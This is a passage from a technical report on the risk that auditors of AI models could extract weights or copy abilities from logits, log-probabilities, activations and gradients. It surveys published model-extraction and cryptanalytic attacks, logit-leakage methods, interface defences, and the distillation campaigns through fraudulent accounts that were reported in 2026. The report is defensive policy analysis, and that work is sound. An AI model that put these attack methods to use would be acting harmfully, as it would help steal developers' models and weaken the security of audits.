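Even this overstates what an extractor gets. The mixing of columns leaves a square matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers undetermined, about 67 million in all, which is a quarter of the size of the layer. A thief couldn't run anything with what remains. The layers that work out that Dallas is in Texas come earlier, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach them from the logits, because the steps before the last layer are non-linear. (Activations and gradients come from inside those layers and need separate evidence.)

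Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though they thought it might make other attacks easier. The width is more obviously a trade secret, since it gives competitors a clue to a model's size. But Finlayson and colleagues doubted that knowing it would help anyone build a better model, and they concluded that companies didn't need to change their interfaces.

They also held this view because the leak is useful to auditors. The set of logits that a model can produce works as a signature that changes when the last layer's weights change. In one test, they took an output from a small open model saved partway through training. The output matched that version's signature but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. An auditor could use such a signature to check that the model on sale is the one that passed the audit. If the logits changed but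 the signature didn't, the developer had probably changed the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of it.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) shows that a model's outputs lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. This ellipse also identifies the model and, as the title suggests, is hard to fake. Any defence that hides the logits would also make such identification harder.

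### Defences and their cost to auditors

Log-probabilities also make ordinary tests more precise. Suppose a model begins its answer to some request with "Sure" once in a thousand tries, and otherwise refuses. An auditor who sees only text would need many thousands of tries to estimate that rate well. With log-probabilities, the auditor could read it from a single response, as long as the interface listed the log-probability of "Sure". Charnock and colleagues make this point when they note that log-probabilities reduce the variance of an evaluation.

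Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the weakness before publishing. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also exposed, changed their interfaces to block the extraction or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for a customer's own prompt in 2023. That removed a convenient way for auditors to measure the probability a model assigns to a given passage without having the model generate it.

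The two teams discussed several defences. The last column of the table shows how each would affect an auditor who has no interest in the weights.

| Defence | Effect on extraction | What an honest auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks the known methods | The ability to steer which tokens the model picks |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Blocks the known methods | The ability to make a token more likely |
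| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query | Makes extraction about ten times as expensive | Log-probabilities for steered text |
| Remove log-probabilities but keep logit bias | Makes extraction more expensive | Any direct reading of probabilities |
| Add noise to the logits | Blocks extraction if there is enough noise | Precision, and perhaps some quality in the answers |
| Limit the number of biased queries for each prompt | Blocks extraction if the limit is low enough | Large tests that steer the answer to one prompt |
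| Redesign the last layer to remove the bottleneck | Blocks extraction | Nothing, but the developer may have to train a new model |

Some of these defenses have problems. To limit queries for each prompt, a company would have to track what all its customers ask, which is bad for their privacy. The company could instead look for suspicious patterns of queries, but Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers have often evaded such detectors. Detection might work better in an audit than with ordinary customers, because the developer knows who the auditors are and roughly what they plan to test.

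The first row of the table is the most attractive for audits because auditors mostly want to read probabilities, while extraction depended on changing them. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs from an interface that returns log-probabilities but has no logit bias, though this doesn't prove that none exists. Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, might also reveal logits.

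### Later work on the same weakness

The underlying cause is the standard softmax design, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) notes is still the most popular choice for modern models. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds a similar regularity in logits over whole sequences of tokens. This finding comes from outputs alone and doesn't depend on the details of any model's last layer.

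The most direct follow-up, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026), studies interfaces that return only the chosen token, without log-probabilities, but still allow logit bias. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that such an interface reveals the differences between logits. It still seemed to hide any constant added to all of them, since adding 10 to every logit, for example, changes neither the probabilities nor the choice of token.

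Chen and Gong found that rounding reveals this amount. A computer stores large numbers less precisely than small ones, so the same bias can round differently depending on the logit's original size. This occasionally changes which token ranks first.

They used the effect to recover the whole last layer of TinyStories-260K, a toy model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64. They still couldn't determine how the columns were mixed, but otherwise the recovered weights were accurate to a few parts in a million. This took about 1.4 million token choices in two of the three runs and 2.7 million in the third, which used twice as many prompts. The last layer contains about an eighth of the model's roughly 260,000 weights, a far larger share than in LLaMA 65B.

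Several limits make this result less alarming. The method used about 98% of its token choices to find the differences between logits, which earlier methods could already do. The rounding effect supplied one more row of 64 numbers. The method also needs logits that stay exactly the same from one query to the next. When Chen and Gong changed how many requests their server processed at once, the logits shifted very slightly, which changed most of the recovered values. They ran every experiment on machines they controlled and tested no commercial service. They say that separate measurements are needed to determine how common the leak is in deployed systems.

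They also propose a simple fix, in which the server subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it adds any bias. In their tests, this removed all trace of the common amount. It changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, though it changed some when they set a bias exactly where two tokens tied, so an auditor would hardly notice it. But the fix hides only the common amount, and the older methods could still recover the differences between logits. Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias therefore takes a useful measurement away from auditors without fully protecting the last layer.

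### What the interfaces return now

The 2024 results are for products that are now largely gone. OpenAI had retired the older models before the paper came out, and its documentation lists shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the two teams studied.

OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still describes logit bias and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, but says that support differs between models. The strongest models offer less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities or let customers control how randomly it picks tokens.

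The restriction seems to have arrived with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user traces it back to o1-preview, the first of these models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted log-probabilities as a rough measure of the model's confidence could get them from those two models only by switching reasoning off. The changelog gives no reason for the restriction, so it may have little to do with protecting weights.

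Anthropic is stricter. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation, for customers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists both log-probabilities and logit bias as "ignored". Log-probabilities are still common elsewhere, and many leading models' interfaces expose the top 20, according to *What do your logits know?*, a paper from Apple by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026).

Because of these changes, giving an auditor log-probabilities can now add to the risk of extraction. In January 2024 it added nothing for any of the five models, because every customer already had the log-probabilities. For GPT-6 Astra, the auditor would be getting access that customers don't have. A developer could keep the added risk small by giving auditors the log-probabilities of only the top 20 tokens and withholding logit bias. Some auditors will need more, for instance to track a dangerous answer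 that the model ranks far below the top 20. If they receive complete logits, the developer should assume that they could also work out the model's width and most of the information in its last layer.

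## What activations and gradients reveal about a model's weights

Logits come from the last step of a model's computation. Activations and gradients also come from the layers before it, which hold most of the weights, so it is natural to expect them to reveal more about the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with white-box access might recover a model's internal parameters, its embedding layers "or even weights".

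Much of the case for letting auditors look inside closed models depends on whether they could rebuild the weights from activations and gradients. If they could, the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed would do little to protect the weights, even if the weights file stayed on the developer's servers.

Charnock and colleagues cite one study for each part of their warning about activations and gradients. The study cited for embedding layers, by Carlini and colleagues, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from log-probabilities, without activations or gradients. The study cited for internal parameters, from 2018, used gradients from small image classifiers. In the 2021 study cited for weights, the attacker received neither activations nor gradients from the target model. Only one of the three studies therefore tested gradients, and none tested activations. The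 warning may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

### Gradients from small image classifiers

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied whether a company that gives out explanations of its model's decisions also gives out the model. The study did not concern safety audits. Companies were using models to help make decisions in medicine, employment and criminal justice, and they faced growing demand to explain those decisions. One popular explanation was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the result. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input.

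For a linear model, it would, because the gradient is simply the list of weights and a single answer reveals the whole model.

The team's theorem is about a slightly more complicated network, which takes *d* input numbers, passes them through one hidden layer of *h* units and produces one output number:

output = *w*₁ × max(*A*₁ · *x*, 0) + … + *w*ₕ × max(*A*ₕ · *x*, 0)

Here *x* is the input, and each *A* is a list of *d* weights for one hidden unit. The unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The remaining weights, *w*₁ to *w*ₕ, combine the units' outputs.

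Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker who can choose inputs and see the output and its gradient can, with high probability, build a network that behaves identically to the original. The number of queries needed is proportional to *h* log *h*. Without gradients, the attacker needs at least on the order of *d* × *h* queries, so gradients reduce the number by a factor of roughly *d*.

Most of this saving arises because an answer with a gradient contains *d* + 1 numbers, while an answer without one contains a single number. The network has *dh* + *h* weights, so for an image of 784 pixels and a network with 100 hidden units, an attacker has 78,500 weights to find. That takes at least 100 answers with gradients, or 78,500 without. The theorem shows that an attacker can get fairly close to this minimum.

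The theorem applies only under certain conditions. No hidden unit's list of weights can be a linear combination of the other units' lists, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. The network can have only one hidden layer, and the team left open whether the result extends to two. The proof also relies on ReLU, which makes the network's output piecewise linear, whereas many modern language models use smoother functions. The size of the saving also depends on the network having a single output number. A language model that returns complete logits already gives tens of thousands of numbers per answer, so the theorem doesn't show how much a gradient would add.

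Milli and colleagues also describe a version of their method that doesn't require access to gradients. It estimates them from outputs, using about *d* times as many queries. In this setting, then, access to gradients greatly reduces the number of queries needed for extraction, but doesn't make extraction possible where it wasn't before. The reduction still matters to a developer who hopes to protect a model by limiting queries, because a limit that is safe for outputs could be far too high for gradients.

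In their experiments, which used larger networks, the researchers trained a copy to match the target's outputs and gradients, then measured how well the copy classified 10,000 test images. They didn't check whether the copy had the same weights as the target, so most of these experiments are better described as distillation with an extra signal than as extraction.

Gradients greatly reduced the number of queries needed to copy simple networks. With gradients, it took 10 queries to make a 95% accurate copy of a small convolutional network (a common design for images) trained to recognise handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 without. For a similar network trained on small colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. For the most complex targets, VGG11 and ResNet-18 (standard image classifiers with 11 and 18 layers), gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy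 by a factor of only about ten. Gradients helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

The advantage therefore seems to shrink as networks become more complex, although this is based on only six target networks. The team also gave the attacker SmoothGrad explanations, which average the gradient over many slightly altered versions of an input, and found practically no difference, so blurring gradients may not make them safe.

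### A classifier built on a public language model

Charnock and colleagues cite the 2021 study *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, by Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues at Microsoft, for "weights". The paper uses "grey-box" in a different sense from the one common in auditing. Its attacker knew most of the model because most of it was public, but had no special view of the target's internals.

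Companies often take a public language model, add a final layer for a particular task and train the result on their own data. The study's main targets were built this way from two versions of BERT, an open model from Google. BERT-base has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers, and BERT-small has 4 layers and a vector of 512. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative and choosing which of three relationships held between two sentences.

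The attacker had a complete copy of the public BERT, could send text to the target, and saw the log-probability of each possible answer. The attacker lacked only the final layer, which for the positive-or-negative task on BERT-base contains 1,538 numbers (2 × 768 weights and two constants).

How well the attack worked depended on whether the company had changed the public layers. The table shows the results for BERT-base.

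| Task | Public layers | Target's accuracy | How often the copy agreed with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Unchanged | 75% | 100% |
| Positive or negative | Trained further | 91% | 83% |
| Relationship between sentences | Unchanged | 43% | 100% |
| Relationship between sentences | Trained further | 83% | 44% |

The attack worked perfectly only against models that few people would want to copy. On the second task, one such target had 43% accuracy, only 10 percentage points better than random guessing. When the company trained all the layers, the model became good, but the attacker's copy of BERT no longer matched the target's version, so the attacker calculated the final layer incorrectly.

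For those better models, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first trained an imitation of the target, then calculated a final layer for it. With enough queries, this usually agreed with the target slightly more often than imitation alone did, by up to four percentage points. Everything below the final layer still came from imitation.

The "weights" in the warning are therefore the last layer of a classifier whose other layers the attacker already had, at least approximately. This has little bearing on a frontier model, because its developer trains it from scratch and publishes none of it. It matters more to a company that adapts an open model and wants to keep its changes secret. Such a company might not notice the attack, which worked with fewer than 2,000 ordinary sentences on the simpler task. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected that rounding the probabilities or adding noise would help,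 but left this for others to test.

### Treating a network like a cipher

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares extracting a model to breaking a cipher. A code-breaker who can choose messages and see them encrypted may be able to work out the secret key. In model extraction, the inputs are the messages and the weights are the key. Cipher designers mainly try to resist such attacks, whereas neural network designers mainly want accuracy. But networks are harder to attack in one respect, because they compute with rounded numbers while ciphers use exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can ruin a delicate calculation.

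The attacker estimated gradients by choosing inputs and comparing the model's outputs, without using any internal signals. According to Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, as of 2021 such methods had recovered weights only from small, fully connected ReLU networks.

In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues published a successor, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. "Polynomial time" means that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. The alternative is usually exponential growth, where each additional unit might double the work and a network of even a few hundred units would be out of reach. With a polynomial-time method, size alone no longer rules out extraction, though the method can still take far too much computation to be practical.

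*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) presents an end-to-end attack on deeper ReLU networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the attacker knows the network's architecture. *Breaking Train to Defend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) attacks a defence that its inventors presented as the first against cryptanalytic extraction.

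### Work on transformers in 2026

Language models are transformers, which are harder to analyse than these simple networks. The attention part of each layer usually has several "heads" that work in parallel with separate weights. Several teams published attacks on parts of this design in 2026.

In January 2026, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* gave a method for recovering a single attention head. That August, Kim and Kim extended the result to several heads in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. For *H* heads and a vector of length *d*, their attacker needs exactly 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries. Under additional conditions, they also recovered a working equivalent of a complete one-layer transformer.

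Kim and Kim's proof assumes that the model's answers and the attacker's calculations are exact. If the answers are slightly off, the error in the recovered weights is at most some multiple of the error in the answers, but Kim and Kim gave a two-head example in which this multiple can be arbitrarily large. Their experiments used 180-digit calculations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for the same problem at about 16 digits, the standard precision in scientific computing.

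The largest result so far is from December. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) attacked a full transformer layer, including the attention and feed-forward parts and the steps that connect them. The attacker knew the architecture and could submit any vectors within a size limit, but saw only the layer's output vector for the last token, with no gradients or view of anything inside the layer.

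All 72 runs succeeded, on layers ranging from 2,128 to 1,049,088 weights. The largest layers each took between about 268,000 and 368,000 queries. Although that is less than half a query per weight, each answer contained 256 numbers, so the attacker collected at least 65 numbers for every weight. The copies were nearly perfect when the target computed at high precision. When it used a coarse 16-bit format of the kind large models use, the copy's output differed from the target's by less than 1%, but the weights of individual feed-forward units in the largest layers were off by up to 3%.

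Zheng and colleagues recovered "effective" weights, which are combinations of the original weights that produce the same results. A thief who wants to run the model could use them just as well as the originals.

The layers in these tests had random, untrained weights. Zheng and colleagues list trained language models as future work, along with several layers in a row and the signals that mark token order in a transformer. They also describe a November study in which Lin and colleagues did recover a transformer with several layers. Those models were also small and synthetic. The attacker saw the complete final vector for every token, and the experiments used 128-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than anything a commercial service uses.

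These last two studies are closer to the auditor's situation than their black-box setting suggests, because a transformer layer's output vector is an activation. However, the attacker in Zheng and colleagues' study attacked one layer in isolation and chose its input vectors. An auditor who only reads activations sends text to a complete model, so each layer's input comes from the layers below it.

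The table below compares the main extraction studies.

| Study | Signal given | What the attacker already knew | Model | Part recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, theorem | Outputs and gradients with respect to inputs | The type of network and its number of units | One hidden layer | An equivalent network |
| Milli and colleagues, experiments | Outputs and gradients with respect to inputs | Usually the architecture and the kind of images | Image classifiers up to ResNet-18 | Abilities; the team didn't compare weights |
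| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Outputs | The architecture | Small ReLU networks | The weights, or an equivalent set |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | Log-probabilities | All the layers of the public model | Classifiers built on BERT | The final layer |
| Carlini and colleagues | Log-probabilities, with logit bias | That the last layer had the standard design | OpenAI's ada and babbage | The last layer |
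| Kim and Kim | One output number | The vector length and number of heads | A one-layer transformer | An equivalent network |
| Lin and colleagues | Final vectors for all tokens | How the model encodes token order | Small synthetic transformers with several layers | An equivalent network |
| Zheng and colleagues | Output vector for the last token | The architecture | One transformer layer with up to 1.05 million random weights | An equivalent layer |

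In these studies, only Milli and colleagues gave the attacker gradients, and those were with respect to inputs, not weights. Researchers have studied gradients with respect to weights mainly because they can expose training text.

### Activations in secure inference

Research on privacy provides more direct evidence about activations. In secure inference, a customer and a company use cryptography to run a model together, so that the company learns nothing about the customer's input and the customer learns only the final answer. The non-linear steps are hard to compute this way, so some systems show the customer intermediate numbers in a shuffled order, in the hope that the shuffling makes them harmless.

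In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge this defence and report extracting weights from the shuffled activations of language models. This result is serious for audits because activations in their original order should reveal at least as much as shuffled ones, since anyone who has the originals can shuffle them.

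Auditors who see activations may not all be able to do the same, because a customer in such a system takes part in the computation and receives intermediate numbers throughout, while an auditor might see the activations of only a few layers, or only the scores that a probe computes from them. But the result shows that activations can leak weights, so there is better support for Charnock and colleagues' warning than the studies they cite. It is still uncertain how much would leak under audit conditions, and from how large a model.

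### The distance to a frontier model

Zheng and colleagues recovered a layer with about a million weights. Even Llama-3.1-8B has more than 7,000 times as many. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and at two bytes per weight, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights, nearly half a million times as many as that layer.

Frontier models differ from the networks in the cryptanalytic studies in more than size. They have dozens of layers, trained weights, and usually a secret architecture, and many use a mixture of experts. The studies avoid most of these complications.

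One explanation for the gap is that the task is very hard. Capable researchers have been extracting networks from their outputs since at least 2018, and commercial models have been an obvious target for most of that time, yet the most anyone has published from a commercial language model is its last layer. The calculations in the newer attacks on transformers can also be fragile. Zheng and colleagues point out that small changes to an input can alter the output by no more than the rounding error, and that an attacker who calculates with greater precision still can't recover what the target has rounded away. These errors could build up over dozens of layers.

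The other explanation is that few people have tried, or that those who tried haven't published. This seems quite likely for activations and gradients. An outsider can't obtain them from a closed model, and nobody needs to extract an open model because anyone can download its weights. As of January 2026, there was no known pilot of white-box access to a closed model, so almost nobody outside the companies could have attempted the attack. A company that tested its own model and succeeded would have good reasons to keep quiet. Even researchers who publish withhold some details, as Carlini and colleagues did with the widths of two OpenAI models.

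The current limits may also not last, because research moved quickly in 2026. In January, the best published result for attention was the recovery of a single head. By December, researchers had recovered a complete layer at the low precision that earlier methods couldn't handle. AI may speed this up further. Zheng and colleagues label their paper as having a "substantial AI contribution" because language models helped them check proofs and write experiment code.

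Many people have studied what a model's outputs reveal, and none has published a recovery of a whole commercial model, which is fairly good evidence that recovering one from outputs alone is hard. The main evidence on gradients is a single 2018 study of image classifiers, so the lack of a larger success shows very little. The evidence on activations is just as thin, but it points towards a real risk. The absence of a published attack on a frontier model therefore doesn't prove that activations and gradients are safe to share, and the existing studies don't prove that an auditor could rebuild such a model from these signals.

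Researchers could use a trained open model to test for leaks directly, without endangering any company's secrets. They would give one team only the signals that an auditor would receive, then compare whatever the team recovered with the real weights. Repeating the test on larger models would show whether the leak shrinks or grows with size. Until someone publishes such a test, it would be prudent to assume that an auditor who collects complete activations or gradients in bulk learns something about the weights. The risk should be much smaller for an auditor who receives only a probe's score or a yes-or-no result, because these contain far less information.

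## Copying a model's abilities by imitation

A thief may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and a student can learn a lot from answers that any customer can buy. In 2026, American AI companies reported campaigns that had collected millions of such answers. Whether an auditor adds to this risk depends on what the auditor receives that customers don't.

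### Learning from text, probabilities and activations

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model (the teacher), saves its answers and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Suppose that, for the prompt about the state containing Dallas, the teacher gives "Austin" a probability of 90%, "Houston" 6% and "banana" almost nothing. A student that learns from text usually sees only "Austin". The teacher would have to answer the same prompt about 17 times, on average, before "Houston" came up once. A student that learns from probabilities finds out from a single example that "Houston" is a plausible mistake and "banana" isn't. If *q* is the probability the student gives a token,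 its training error in the two cases is:

error on text = −log *q*(Austin)

error on probabilities = −[0.90 × log *q*(Austin) + 0.06 × log *q*(Houston) + …]

The student can reduce the error on text just by assigning a higher probability to "Austin". It has to match the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary to minimise the error on probabilities.

Activations could also show the student how the teacher reached its answer, for instance that it represented Texas along the way. The model computes token probabilities from its activations, then uses those probabilities to pick a token. Each step discards information, so the activations contain more than the probabilities do. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most 17 bits. The model computes the logits for that choice from a final vector of 4,096 numbers, and the main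 vectors from all 32 layers contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

Training a student model on activations as well as outputs doesn't always make it better. Much of what is in the activations may have no bearing on the answer, and a student with fewer layers or shorter vectors can't copy them directly.

### How much the extra signals help

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared training on a teacher model's text with training on its probabilities. The teacher was a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, and the student was one with 7 billion. The paper scored answers to instructions by their overlap with reference answers, and the teacher got 29.7. The student got 27.5 when trained on the teacher's written answers and 27.4 when trained on its probabilities in the standard way. It got 29.0 with the paper's own method, which uses the teacher's probabilities to judge text the student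 has written. Depending on the method, probabilities either made almost no difference or closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to the teacher. The better method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that someone else supplies, and OpenAI stopped returning those in 2023.

In *TinyBERT* (2020), Jiao, Yin and colleagues taught a student with 14.5 million weights to imitate BERT-base, which has about 110 million. The student averaged 75.6 on four language tests with all the training signals, 73.5 without the teacher's probabilities, and only 56.3 without the activations from the teacher's layers. But the student's early general training had also come from those activations, and the team removed them without replacing them, so a thief who started from a good open model would probably gain much less from activations. The student's design also made its layers easy to match to the teacher's,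 and both models were tiny by current standards.

### From a "false promise" to reasoning models

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) made a good case that imitation hardly worked. Several open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this impression, the team trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated these models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the data didn't cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the team concluded that open developers would do better to improve their underlying models.

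That conclusion now looks too reassuring, largely because of reasoning models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, a gain that imitating style alone can't explain.

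Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) contradicts the 2023 finding more directly. In the company's own research, distillation improved a student's dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. But Anthropic gives no scores and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Part of the older conclusion also still holds. The Qwen student started out much stronger than the 2023 students, so the 1,000 examples may mostly have taught it to use abilities it already had.

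### The campaigns reported in 2026

Within two weeks in February 2026, three American companies accused others of copying their models' abilities by imitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world and calls them "model extraction", although they collect answers and don't reconstruct weights.

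On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (The News) reports that, according to the memo, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and disguised where their requests came from. The press reports do not give the number of exchanges.

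Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, which would be normal for one busy customer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

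By September the numbers were much larger. The table gives Anthropic's counts, all of them minimums, beside those from February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |
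| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Lawfare reported that Anthropic, in an earlier letter to US lawmakers, put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, but that count stopped on 5 June. These figures also overstate the number of training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

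Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the general charge in a joint September advisory, in which they named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. But the advisory is carelessly written in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, more than six months after R1.

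The accused companies said little. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo, according to The News. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

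China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that after the American advisory, the ministry again called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. The technique is common, but that doesn't settle the more specific charge that these companies used false accounts to get around a ban on their access.

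### How an audit compares in size

Auditors seldom publish how many prompts they send. Public descriptions of audits usually give the time allowed or the number of tests instead, so any comparison of prompt counts has to be rough.

AuditBench used 896 runs to test each tool, which gives some idea of the scale of automated auditing. If we assume, for illustration, that each run involved 30 exchanges with the target, testing one tool would produce about 27,000 exchanges. That is less than a fifth of the smallest total in Anthropic's February report and about 1/5,600 of Alibaba's total.

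Over the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum, an auditor would need to send 7,500 prompts a day to match DeepSeek's February total, which software could do easily. Matching Alibaba's total would take more than 7 million prompts a day, over twice the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic measured. A large automated audit could therefore be as big as a small distillation campaign, but an audit as big as the largest campaign would be impossible to overlook.

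The small number of transcripts offers only limited protection, however, since 1,000 examples were enough to improve the Qwen student considerably. Muennighoff and colleagues picked those examples from about 59,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality. An honest auditor picks prompts to find faults, so the transcripts should be less useful for general training. They could still be useful for training a model in the subject of the audit, and many audits are about hacking or biological weapons.

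### What an auditor's access adds

If a model is already on sale, giving auditors its ordinary text answers adds almost nothing to the risk that someone will copy its abilities. Paying customers can collect the same answers, and a company barred from buying them has evidently obtained millions through false accounts. Someone trying to copy the model would do better to use thousands of anonymous accounts than to go through an auditor whose identity is known and who has signed a contract.

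Auditors' access adds more risk when it includes text that customers don't get. Google and Anthropic show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning, partly because the full version is useful for training a student model, and several of the campaigns tried hard to obtain it. Charnock and colleagues would give auditors the raw reasoning at AL1, their lowest level of access. A thief distilling the model may well find this "black-box" access more useful than log-probabilities, which many auditors would have to request separately.

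The risk of imitation also depends on the model. Anthropic reports that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It also reports that Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and turned to models that Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected. An auditor who tests an unreleased model, or a version without its safety filters, may therefore hold transcripts that no customer could buy.

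Activations might add more per example than any of these, but nobody has published a test on a model of frontier size. The TinyBERT result suggests that activations help most when someone is training a small student from scratch with a design close to the teacher's. Activations are also bulky. A developer can keep the raw numbers on its own servers and return only a probe's score, which would be nearly useless for distillation.

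As companies get better at stopping customers from distilling their models, an auditor's account will become relatively more valuable to distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Such defences could also interfere with audits. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability, and many safety tests fit that description. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and an auditor who received altered answers would unknowingly assess the wrong behaviour.

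Developers will therefore have to exempt auditors from some of these defences. Someone trying to copy the model would have reason to steal an exempt account that shows its raw reasoning. A cap on the number of queries, based on the audit plan, would limit how much they could copy, and it would not change any of the answers the auditor sees.

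## What internal signals reveal about training data and prompts

Copying a model or its abilities mainly hurts the developer. Leaked text can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the audit, such as a patient whose medical record ended up in the training data, or a customer who asked a chatbot for advice about a divorce.

A patient's record in the training data may leave traces in the model's weights. A customer's question in a prompt shapes the activations and logits that the model computes while it answers. Activations can reveal practically everything about the prompt, but it's much less clear that they reveal anything extra about the training data.

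### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

A model's probabilities for the next token contain a good deal of information about the prompt. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Model Inversion* by replacing one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. Many words later, the model's most likely next tokens were almost the same as before, but the exact probabilities of the unlikely ones still differed.

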